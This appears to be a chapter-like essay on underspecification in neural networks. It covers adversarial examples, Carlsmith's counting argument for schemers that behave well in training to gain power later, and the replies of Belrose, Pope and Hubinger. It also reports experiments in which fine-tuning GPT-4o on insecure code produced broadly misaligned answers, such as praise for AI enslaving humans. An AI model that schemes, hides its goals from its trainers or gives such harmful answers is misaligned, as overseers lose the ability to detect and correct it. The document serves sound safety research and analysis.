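### When the test score does predict performance elsewhere

A test score can still be informative when conditions change. BiT scored 10 points higher than ResNet-50 on ordinary images and did 12 to 42 points better on every stress test in the table. These differences are much larger than the variation between seeds.

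In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared many models on ordinary and shifted versions of CIFAR-10, ImageNet, and datasets of satellite images and wildlife photographs. Models that were more accurate on the ordinary images were usually also more accurate on the shifted ones, and after a suitable rescaling the two accuracies lay close to a straight line. The pattern held across network designs, training set sizes and lengths of training.

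The two findings are compatible because the studies vary different things. Miller and colleagues compared models whose ordinary accuracy varied widely, and over such a range the general trend outweighs the variation around it. D'Amour and colleagues held ordinary accuracy nearly constant and measured what still varied. Someone choosing between an old network and a much better one can usually expect the better one to cope better with new conditions, but scores of 75.8% and 76.0% are almost no evidence about which of two runs will do so. Even if the trend were perfect, all the models on the line could do much worse on the shifted images than on the ordinary ones.

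The trend also has exceptions. Miller and colleagues found weaker relations for some kinds of artificial damage to CIFAR-10 images and for tissue slides from other hospitals. In an example from D'Amour and colleagues, 1,000 linear models predicted pressure inside the eye from genetic variants. Many variants nearly always occur together, so each model used a different representative from each group. All the models did about equally well on British test subjects but varied much more on others, and the correlation between the two scores was only 0.135. In general, the trend should break down when models rely to different degrees on a pattern that holds in one population but not the other.

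### Adversarial examples

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered, usually too slightly for people to notice, so that a network gives the wrong answer. To find one, the attacker computes the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel value, instead of each weight as in training, and moves every value a little in the direction that raises the loss.

The changes can be tiny because there are so many of them. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose a network's score changes by 0.01 per unit of each value, in one direction or the other, and the attacker shifts every value by 0.004 in the harmful direction. The score then moves by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.004, or about 6. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel and would typically move it by less than 0.02. Testing on ordinary images therefore doesn't reveal the weakness, even if the images contain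 a lot of random noise.

One explanation is that the training set has no examples in some directions around an ordinary image, so the network's behaviour there is arbitrary. D'Amour and colleagues analyse a simplified network in which this happens. Its first layer has fixed random weights, and training sets only the second layer's weights. They shifted all the inputs slightly in a direction chosen to harm one such network, and its error roughly tripled. The same shift barely affected a second network that had different random weights but the same accuracy on unshifted inputs.

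Real adversarial examples often transfer, however, meaning that separately trained networks often mislabel the same image. If the errors were purely arbitrary, there would be no reason for this. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) proposes that the networks have all learned the same patterns in the data. Some patterns are *robust*, meaning that they survive small changes to the pixels, and people can usually see them. Others are *non-robust*. They help to predict the label of an unaltered image, but people do not perceive them and a small change can reverse them.

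Their best-known experiment tests whether such patterns are predictive. They altered each photograph in a training set slightly until a trained network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then labeled it with that class. For example, they altered a photograph of a dog until the network classified it as a cat, then labeled it "cat". To a person, nearly every label in the new set is wrong. They then trained a new network on only these images and labels, and it did well on unaltered photographs with their true labels. Since learning from the visible content would have led it to the wrong classes, the new network must have learned from the alterations, and what it learned also held for photographs of real cats.

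In the account by Ilyas and colleagues, the training data favour functions that use the non-robust patterns, because using them improves the score. On this account, adversarial examples are more like the case of the surgeon's ink than a choice between models with equal scores. The account also explains why *adversarial training*, in which the training set includes altered images with their correct labels, produces networks that are harder to mislead but usually less accurate on ordinary images.

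Several research groups replied in the journal *Distill*. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical discussion of the debate, even the initial sceptics eventually replicated and extended the results. In one reply, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran showed that the explanation does not cover every case by constructing adversarial examples that do not transfer to other networks and from which a new network learns nothing useful. Both kinds therefore exist, and the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues does not establish how common each is.

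The experiment measures how useful non-robust patterns are to another network that learns from labels. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects to this definition of "useful". It argues that if non-robust patterns were as useful as natural patterns, a network should be able to learn good general representations of images from them alone, and concludes that they are not real features in this sense.

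Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the cause inside the network. A layer can represent more features than it has neurons if few features are present at a time, which is called *superposition*. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the layer's activity, and with more features than dimensions the directions must overlap. Suppose that a fully present feature has a value of 1, and that one feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 400 others. Raising each of the 400 by 0.05 adds 0.005 apiece to the apparent strength of the first, for a total of 2, twice the value of a fully present feature. Ordinary images rarely produce such a combination, but an attacker can search for one.

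Gorton and Lewis tested whether superposition makes networks easier to attack, using small networks that had to pass 100 features through 20 neurons. When they made features rarer, the networks used more superposition and generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced the superposition. In ResNet18 they could test only whether adversarial training reduces superposition, because nobody knows how to set the amount of superposition in a real network. Their indirect measure suggested that it does. They conclude that superposition is at least one cause of this vulnerability and may be the main one, but say that the field has no consensus.

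The two accounts may describe the same thing. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to fit into the same number of neurons. On artificial data where the researchers knew which features were non-robust, the network dropped exactly those. The paper still describes the origin of adversarial examples as an open problem.

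### Same outputs, different workings

The clock-addition networks of Zhong and colleagues gave the right answer for every possible sum, so no further labelled example could have favoured the Clock procedure over the Pizza procedure as their internal method.

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) give a visual example in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. Their networks take the coordinates of a pixel and output its colour, so each network draws one picture, such as a skull. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose their favourites among randomly varied images over many generations. The researchers used SGD to train other networks to draw the same pictures. The outputs were almost identical, but the networks' internal representations differed. In the evolved skull network, changing a single weight could open or close the mouth while the rest stayed intact.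 In the SGD network, changing one weight tended to distort the picture in ways that did not correspond to its parts.

They call the second kind of organisation a *fractured entangled representation*, which splits up related information and mixes unrelated information. They demonstrated it in very small networks that each drew a single picture, and they suspect that large models have it too.

Two networks that give the same output for every possible input can still behave differently once someone edits their weights or trains them further. Zhang, Chan and colleagues showed that two clock-addition networks with perfect accuracy can differ in how much they forget when they are trained to memorise new examples.

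For larger tasks, nobody can check every input, so a network's internal workings become evidence about how it will behave on the unchecked ones. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that networks with equal training scores behave differently on new inputs because they use different internal algorithms and representations. They conclude that behavioural tests cannot provide enough assurance for widely used systems. One could accept the premise but doubt the conclusion, since inspecting a large network may be less reliable than testing it widely. The paper discusses the objection that fully understanding the internal structure may be impossible.

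Other evidence suggests that training leaves less open than these examples imply. Moschella and colleagues (2022) described each input by how closely a network's response to it resembles the same network's responses to a fixed set of reference inputs. These descriptions were similar enough across separately trained networks that the first part of one network could feed the last part of another without further training. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) mapped the internal structure of a small language model trained with four seeds and found the large-scale layout very similar across them, although it examined only one of the four closely. Huh and colleagues (2024) make a stronger claim. Their platonic representation hypothesis is that as models improve, even those trained on different kinds of data converge on a shared representation of the world.

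The convergence is uneven. *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* (2026) compared three image networks that had learned in different ways. For each photograph, the researchers listed the 50 images that each network represented as most similar to it, then measured how much the networks' lists overlapped. Simple classifiers built on the three networks were all correct for 68.3% of the photographs with an average overlap of at least 40%, but for only 24.1% of those with an average overlap below 10%. The networks' representations therefore tended to be more alike for photographs that were easy to classify.

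Networks with similar representations can also follow different procedures, because measures of similarity compare which inputs a network treats as alike, and a later layer can use that information in different ways. Theiss and colleagues showed that networks can compute the same function with dissimilar representations. The evidence for convergence comes mostly from networks trained on large and varied datasets, while the clearest counterexamples come from networks trained on one narrow task. A network that has to predict many things plausibly has fewer workable forms of internal organisation, but these comparisons do not test that directly.

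### What narrows the choice

In the cat model, a single correctly labelled black cat is enough to ensure that shape outweighs colour, because classifying both (−2, 1) and (2, 1) as cats requires w₂ > 2w₁ and w₂ > −2w₁. Real tasks have many more dimensions than shape and colour. If all the cats in the training set are indoors, a black cat doesn't help separate "cat" from "animal on a carpet". However many examples the training set has, an enormous number of functions still fit it.

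Variety in the training data reduces the variation between seeds more than quantity does. When Ginjala and colleagues increased their training data from 100 to 460 hours of similar, clear recordings, the variation between seeds grew. It shrank when they increased the data to 960 hours and included more difficult recordings. At 460 hours, the seed affected 23 of 30 measures of inequality between groups of speakers more than a large change in audio compression did. At 960 hours, this was true of only 6. A separate experiment to isolate the effect of variety also suggested that it helps, but was too small to be conclusive.

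Examples that do favour the intended model can still be too few. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues illustrate this with a result from *singular learning theory*, a branch of statistics that studies models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. It assigns each region of weight space a cost of roughly

n × (average loss) + λ × ln n

where n is the number of examples and λ measures the complexity of the solution. The region with the lowest cost is the most probable. Suppose that the rule "white with four legs" has a loss 0.01 higher than the rule "cat", because a few black cats are present, but a λ that is lower by 10. The simpler rule is then more probable until 0.01 × n exceeds 10 × ln n, which happens at about 9,100 examples. The result concerns Bayesian inference, which weighs all settings of the weights by how well they explain the data. That SGD behaves similarly is a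 hypothesis.

Stress tests can detect a shortcut that works on both the training set and an ordinary test set. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) uses images of an object from one class overlaid with a texture from another, so that a classifier's answer shows which of the two it relies on. It also uses versions that suppress one cue, because testing only with conflicting cues can oversimplify how a classifier uses them. Someone has to think of a cue before they can test for it. A good result on one stress test is also weak evidence of a good result on another, since D'Amour and colleagues found that results on different stress tests were often only weakly related when ordinary accuracy was the same.

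Once a test has revealed a shortcut, removing it may not lower the model's score on the ordinary test set. D'Amour and colleagues studied a model that predicts kidney injury from hospital records and found that it relied partly on the time of day at which staff had ordered blood tests. In a preliminary experiment, a version trained without the times predicted equally well on the ordinary test set. We would expect this from underspecification, where a better model with the same score already exists. With the surgeon's ink, however, removing the cue lowers the score.

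Comparing several trained models can reveal undecided cases that nobody thought to test, because the models disagree about them. For data in tables, *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) found that a small set of models closely reproduced the level of disagreement among about two million, provided that the models differed in their training data as well as their settings. Haghighat and colleagues reduce the disagreement by correcting training labels that no good model can reproduce and by using held-out examples to repair predictions in regions where models conflict. These repairs need labelled examples from those regions, so they cannot help with black cats if there are no labelled examples of them.

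Agreement between models is weaker evidence than disagreement, because models can all make the same mistake. All 50 copies of ResNet-50 did badly on pixelated images, and every version of the cat model with conspicuous colour rejects black cats. For the same reason, averaging the answers of several models may not help. D'Amour and colleagues warn that an average over equally accurate models, some of which generalise poorly, can do worse in new conditions than one carefully chosen model.

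Models can also agree on an answer for different reasons. Two networks might both label a photograph "cat", one mainly because of the ears and the other mainly because of the carpet. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls this *decision-basis multiplicity* and looks for it by estimating how much each part of the input contributed to each model's answer. The paper cautions that a difference between these estimates does not prove that the networks use different mechanisms.

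## What can be predicted by counting models

If many models fit the training data equally well, one might try to predict what kind of model training will produce by counting how many there are of each kind. Such a *counting argument* has four steps:

1. Many of the models that fit the training data have some property X.
2. Few of the fitting models lack X.
3. Training is roughly indifferent among fitting models.
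4. So training will probably produce a model with X.

Step 4 follows for any learner that satisfies step 3. For example, 16 functions fit 12 labelled four-pixel images, and 15 of them mislabel at least one of the other four images. A learner that draws uniformly from those 16 functions will therefore mislabel at least one image with probability 15/16. Whether neural networks satisfy step 3 is a separate question, and most of the debate about it concerns one application of the argument.

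### Counting schemers

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines whether training might produce a *schemer*, a model that behaves well in training in order to gain power later for other goals. Carlsmith assumes that the model makes plans in pursuit of goals, and that training gives it a *reward*, a score for how well it does in each *episode* (stretch of activity). To be a schemer, the model must also know that it is in training, care about what happens after the episode ends, and expect that a high reward now will give it or other AI systems more power later.

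Suppose a model is rewarded for collecting gold coins. To get a high reward without scheming, it needs a fairly specific goal: gold coins, something that almost always goes with them, or the reward itself. A schemer's goal can be almost anything, such as paperclips, staples or happiness over all time, because collecting coins helps it get through training whatever its goal is. In this sense, more possible schemers than non-schemers get a high reward.

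Under the *strict* counting argument, it follows from this that, other things equal, SGD will select a schemer. Carlsmith relies more on a *hazy* version: there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still get a high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. He admits that this version is not very principled, but it accounts for much of his belief that scheming could happen.

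He is wary of the strict version because SGD might favour one whole class of models over another. He compares this to guessing where a man called Bob ate, in an area with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If Bob prefers Mexican food, the ratio is a poor guide. Someone who doesn't know Bob's taste might start by giving each cuisine, rather than each restaurant, a roughly equal chance. But if each class of model gets an equal chance, a longer list of possible goals no longer makes scheming more likely, so the hazy version depends much less on the count.

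The counting argument also conflicts with a common account of scheming, that a model schemes to stop training from changing its goal. Carlsmith credits this objection to Katja Grace. All schemers behave alike in training, so the reward doesn't keep a schemer's goal fixed, and a goal of making paperclips could drift into making staples. Having more interchangeable goals therefore strengthens the counting argument but makes a schemer less able to rely on keeping its own goal. Carlsmith considers ways around this, for example that the model might tolerate some drift or want AI systems in general to gain power.

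### The same argument applied to overfitting

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) answered with a parody of the argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. In the parody, a network that generalises must compute a fairly specific function, while a network that *overfits* (fits the training examples but fails on new ones) can do almost anything on new inputs. There are therefore more overfitting models, so SGD should select one. Trained networks usually generalise, so Belrose and Pope conclude that something must be wrong with this form of argument.

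Belrose and Pope use the example of the network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems, a result from Caballero and colleagues (2022). About 10^430,096,561 functions fit those problems. Belrose and Pope tried to calculate what share of these functions get more than half of the other sums right, but their software rounded the answer to zero. By the Chernoff bound, the share is below 10^−184,000,000. If step 3 held for functions, the network would have had practically no chance of learning to add, yet networks trained on this task do generalise to new problems.

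Bad functions can't be left out of the count on the grounds that networks cannot compute them, because the poisoned models of Huang and colleagues fit the training data and fail on new images. Belrose and Pope add that if the parody were right, larger networks would do worse, because they can compute more functions. They report that in practice wider networks generalise at least as well as narrow ones if the programmer adjusts the starting weights and step size to the width. They also cite Miller and colleagues for the finding that training performance predicts test performance, but that study compared accuracy on ordinary test images with accuracy on shifted ones.

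The parody shows that steps 1 and 2 are not enough to support the conclusion, but step 3 could still hold for some properties. Unlike an overfitter, a schemer gives the right answers on ordinary test data. Training could strongly favour models that generalise to similar inputs without favouring either of two such models that differ only in what they would do after training.

### Indifference depends on how one divides the possibilities

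Step 3 applies the *principle of indifference*, which gives each possible outcome the same probability if there is no reason to favour any of them. Belrose and Pope reject the principle. They argue that it works for dice because people make dice to behave that way, and even then only if the outcomes are the six faces. If every orientation in space were equally likely, dice would often come to rest on a corner. If the only outcomes were "it happens" and "it doesn't", any event would get a probability of 50%.

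*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a forum post, uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate the problem. A triangle with three equal sides is inside a circle, with its corners on the circle. A *chord* is a straight line from one point on the circle to another. How likely is a random chord to be longer than a side of the triangle?

- Choose both ends at random, and turn the triangle so that one corner lies at the first end. The chord is longer than a side if the second end falls on the part of the circle between the other two corners, which is 1/3 of the whole.
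- Choose a random point on a random radius, and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius. The chord is longer if the point lies in the inner half of the radius, which has a chance of 1/2.
- Choose a random point inside the circle as the chord's midpoint. The chord is longer if the point lies within half a radius of the centre, a region with 1/4 of the area.

Each method treats something as uniformly random, but the methods give different answers. The post concludes that "random" has no meaning until someone specifies how to sample.

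The same is true of a single neuron that outputs yes when w₁p + w₂q is above zero. If the only training example is again (1,0), labelled yes, the chance that the chosen model also outputs yes for (1,1) depends on how one chooses the model.

| How the model is chosen | Chance of yes for (1,1) |
|---|---|
| Uniform draw from all functions that fit | 1/2 |
| Random weights, redrawn until they fit | 3/4 |
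| Gradient descent, stopped as soon as the model fits | 5/8 |
| Gradient descent, continued for long enough | 1 |

Unlike the chord, a real network has a definite sampling process, because its training program specifies how to draw the starting weights and what to do with them. We can therefore assign a probability to the outcome of training despite the paradox, but that probability has to come from the sampling process rather than from a list of possible outcomes.

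Some readers of *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* thought the post conceded too little to counting. One argued that friendly goals would take up a tiny share of almost any reasonable space of possible minds, such as all weight settings of a huge transformer. The reply gave an example from biology. Perhaps only a minute share of the DNA sequences that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce one with legs, but evolution produces legs easily. The reply also accepted that counts are some evidence, but weaker evidence the less the counting reflects how people actually train these systems.

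Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares such reasoning with that of creationists who count the possible sequences of a protein, find that hardly any work, and conclude that nature could not have found a working one at random. Natural selection doesn't draw whole proteins from a uniform distribution, so the objection doesn't apply to it. Gradient descent doesn't draw whole models that way either, and it routinely reaches behaviour that random weights would practically never produce, such as that of the language model Pythia 31M.

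### Whether goals are the right thing to count

A defender of the schemer argument could try to avoid the parody by applying the principle of indifference only to goals. Belrose and Pope discuss a proposal by the philosopher Michael Huemer to apply the principle only to variables that explain the others. If a model stored its goal in a separate component, and the rest of the model worked toward whatever goal was stored there, the goal would explain the behaviour. The defender could then be indifferent over goals without being indifferent over behaviours.

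Belrose and Pope doubt that training produces such a component, because a network that can pursue any goal has to keep information that its task doesn't need. They think a network learns many habits that different situations trigger, and that people describe the result as a goal when that description is useful. Carlsmith also thinks it quite likely that a model's goals would be hard to separate from its abilities.

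Even a stored objective may predict behaviour poorly. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes many plans for an operation and a classifier picks the one it rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With enough proposals, they expect the chosen plan to be an adversarial example for the classifier, such as one in which the staff keep cleaning the operating theatre and never operate. They see no reason why it would be a clever scheme to prevent lawsuits.

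Belrose and Pope also discuss a frog that snaps at flies. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection could not have made the frog aim at flies instead of small black dots, since the two usually coincide in its surroundings. Belrose and Pope reply that the frog has no precise inner aim for selection to fix, and that selection only has to produce the right behaviour in situations the frog is likely to meet. This answers Fodor's puzzle, but the difference between flies and dots still matters for behaviour, whether or not one calls it a difference in goals. The frog would go hungry in a place with many black dots that are not flies, just as a model trained only on white cats may fail on black ones.

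### Counting programs or weights

Evan Hubinger, whose earlier work on scheming was one of Carlsmith's main sources, replied in the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. He agreed that counting functions is unsound, but objected that his own arguments counted programs or weight settings. He thought the parody therefore failed, because it assumes that there is only one way to implement the function that generalises. Many programs draw the same straight line through a set of points. For example, adding useless instructions to the simplest such program produces another one.

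Another commenter gave a rough calculation, shown here with round numbers. Suppose a network works like a program file of one megabyte, or eight million bits. A table that memorises the training data takes up half of the file, and the other four million bits can be anything, so there are about 2^4,000,000 such files. A rule that generalises might take only 1,000 bits, which leaves 7,999,000 bits free and gives about 2^7,999,000 files. Files that use the rule outnumber those that memorise by a factor of 2^3,999,000, so the corrected count predicts that networks generalise. This count is a cruder version of the prior P(f), which also gives simple functions a larger share of weight space.

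This makes counting a valid method, but it leaves the number of schemers unknown. Belrose and Pope's side replied that it is at least clear why someone might think there are more schemers among functions, but that the claim that more weight settings produce schemers is empirical and could easily be false. They suggested making the argument with the Gaussian process approximation for wide networks. Hubinger welcomed the idea but thought it would be hard to connect such a prior to a property like deception.

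One commenter gave a different reply to the parody, suggesting that early networks often did overfit and stopped only after researchers found ways to prevent it. If so, the absence of overfitting today doesn't show that people should have dismissed the worry in advance, and nobody has yet found the corresponding methods for scheming. This is partly right, because people did choose today's designs and training recipes for their results. But the small Inception network of Zhang, Bengio and colleagues did well on new images without the usual methods for preventing overfitting, and even untrained ReLU networks favour simple functions. Some of the tendency to generalise therefore does not come from methods that researchers added to prevent overfitting.

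### Counting with weights for simplicity

If simpler models are more probable, the schemer argument becomes a claim about simplicity. Steven Byrnes, in a comment on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, described counting and simplicity as two forms of the same argument. In the counting form, a list of arbitrary goals, beginning with "aardvark" and "abacus", is much longer than a list that contains only "helpfulness". In the simplicity form, a specification that leaves the goal blank is shorter than one that fills in "helpfulness", and whatever bits happen to be in the blank become the goal. Neither form implies that networks will overfit.

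The reviewer Byrnes was answering doubted that goal counts work like this. Langosco and colleagues (2023) trained a program to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand edge of a video game level, and the program learned to go right instead. Putting the coin in random places in only a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed this. Countless strange rules would also have fitted those episodes, but the program learned the intended one, presumably because it was simpler.

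Byrnes is right that the two cases differ. Moving the coin penalises a program that always goes right but not a schemer, which would collect the coin wherever it was, whatever its final goal. More examples of this kind therefore narrow the choice among ordinary rules but not among schemers. Byrnes added that scheming is far beyond the video game program, and that the count provides negligible evidence about a system for which scheming is not a realistic possibility. He also granted that deceiving takes extra computation, because the model has to keep track of both the truth and its story.

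Carlsmith tries to estimate how much simpler a schemer could be. Suppose that a model with a trillion weights uses 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as "honesty". Each concept then takes about a million weights, so a goal that did without one would save at most a millionth of the model. The actual saving would be smaller, because a schemer also has to understand what its trainers want and so needs the concept anyway. It would save only the weights needed to make that concept a goal. If the model has 2^50 concepts, a 50-bit label is enough to pick out any of them, and at one weight per bit the label takes up one twenty-billionth of the model.

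Whether this advantage is small depends on why simplicity matters. Carlsmith finds it most plausible that simplicity matters because a simpler algorithm leaves more weights free for earning reward, and 50 weights out of a trillion are trivial for that purpose. But if each additional bit of description halves a model's prior probability, a model with a description 50 bits shorter is 2^50, or about 10^15, times as probable. The experiments with random networks suggest that probability falls in roughly this way for functions of a few pixels. Nobody has shown that it does so for the label of a goal in a large trained model.

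Scheming may also need extra machinery, for example to work out when to stop cooperating, and this could add more complexity than a simpler goal removes. And if training favoured the simplest possible goal regardless of its content, we would expect odd results, such as Carlsmith's example of a model that learns to collect gold coins but ends up with the goal of getting as much hydrogen as possible. He is sceptical of such predictions, partly because they ignore the path that training takes.

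### Emergent misalignment

Experiments on language models allow a more direct test of step 3, because researchers can train a model on data that fit two recognisable kinds of behaviour and see which one it learns. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported such a case in 2025 and describe it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They *fine-tuned* OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further, using 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no comment on it.

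The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new programming requests. It also gave *misaligned* answers, meaning harmful ones that its developers did not intend, to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. One such answer was that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers. Betley and colleagues call this effect *emergent misalignment*. The rate of misaligned answers was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

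In control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. Betley and colleagues infer that the intention the examples seem to express matters as well as their content. The effect also appeared after fine-tuning on sequences of numbers that a model had written under instructions to be evil, with the instructions removed. In that case it was strongest when the questions were formatted like the training data.

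A model that writes insecure code and is otherwise harmless would also have fit the examples. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts surveyed before the discovery was published found the result highly unexpected. It could not have been predicted by assuming a uniform draw from the functions that fit the training examples either, since nearly all of them would answer other questions with gibberish.

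In a research update, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner and Soligo looked for the reason by deliberately producing the narrow model. They fine-tuned a language model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. About 60% of its answers to medical questions then contained bad advice, and about 40% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. Adding good advice on other subjects to the training data did not confine the misalignment to medicine. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad advice. When they diluted the bad advice enough to prevent this, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

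The researchers succeeded by penalizing any change in the model's answers outside medicine, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original model. With this penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. If the penalty was too weak, the model could seem misaligned only on medicine but have a broader misalignment that was too slight to show until the researchers scaled up the changes to its weights.

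Turner and Soligo could now compare a narrow and a general solution to the same task. They did this for three kinds of fine-tuning, all of which changed only one of the model's 48 layers, and found the same differences each time:

- The general solution had a lower loss on the medical training data.
- It reached a low loss with a smaller change to the model.
- When they added random noise to the learned change, its loss rose more slowly.
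- When they removed the penalty from a narrow model and continued training, the model became broadly misaligned.

The first difference means that the data favoured one of the two solutions, though not the one a person would expect. A reader asked why a generally malicious model should be better at giving bad medical advice. One of the researchers suggested, as an untested idea, that the narrow model has to recognise medical questions and sometimes fails. Even rare failures can raise the average loss a lot. Suppose the general model always gives the expected word a probability of 0.6, for an average loss of 0.51. A narrow model that gives it 0.7 in 95% of cases and 0.001 in the rest has a higher average probability, 0.67, but also a higher average loss, 0.68. The reader was not convinced, because language models are good at recognising medical questions.

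The other differences resemble factors that matter in ordinary training, where gradient descent tends to reach solutions that need only a small change, and a solution that withstands noise probably has more low-loss weight settings around it. But here the model has already learned from a vast amount of text before fine-tuning starts, so the relevant prior is the one left by that earlier training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict how misaligned its answers to them would be afterwards. They also tried other learning schedules, but found no strong runs that fitted the data as well and stayed better aligned. Turner and Soligo leave open why language models develop such an easily reached representation of general misalignment.

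The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the misalignment but found it very sensitive to minor features of the data. A few good examples seemed to remove it almost at once, but the fix no longer lasted once the lengths of the answers were evened out. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate for the same answers changes substantially with the judge or threshold used, and describes the reason for such broad generalisation as still contested.

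Emergent misalignment is not scheming, because Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as diffuse and not directed at a goal, and a model that openly praises the enslavement of humans is not hiding anything. It still bears on Belrose and Pope's claim that deep learning is strongly biased toward networks that generalise the way people want. The bias was strong here too, but toward a result that hardly anyone wanted or foresaw.

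### From a count to a probability

Predicting the result of training requires the chance q(f) that training ends at each fitting function f. The probability that the trained function has property X is the sum of q(f) over the fitting functions that have X. A counting argument over functions assigns the same q(f) to every fitting function. Guess and check makes q(f) proportional to P(f). For gradient descent, q(f) also depends on the optimiser, the step size and when training stops.

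A count can settle the matter if q(f) does not vary too much. Let r be the largest value of q(f) among the fitting functions divided by the smallest. Then

odds of X ≥ (number with X / number without X) / r

If 15 fitting functions have X and one does not, X is more likely than not as long as r is below 15. For networks, r can be very large. In the seven-pixel task, P(f) as estimated by Valle Pérez and colleagues varies so much between functions that X could be improbable even if all but one of the fitting functions had it.

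Some conclusions don't require probabilities. If no weight setting of a network computes a function, training cannot produce that function. If some models that fit the training data have a property, the data do not exclude that property. To exclude it, a programmer needs different data, a different test or a known bias in the training method. Carlsmith's hazy counting argument supports the claim that the data do not exclude schemers, provided that scheming is a workable strategy. It does not determine what probability to assign to that possibility.

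Refuting the counting argument for scheming does not establish how likely training is to produce a schemer. Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising by itself is perhaps 0.1% or less. Besides rejecting the counting argument, they argue that networks are biased toward functions whose output changes little when the input does, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour abruptly at a subtle sign that it could escape. This bias is relevant, but enough training examples can overcome it, as they did when ordinary networks learned parity.

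Repeated training gives a direct estimate of such probabilities. If 50 runs with different seeds all lack X, the chance of X in that training setup is probably below about 6%, at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs, all without X. The method works for properties that a test can detect, such as failure on pixelated images. A schemer, by definition, behaves well when it believes it is in training, so an ordinary behavioural test could miss it.
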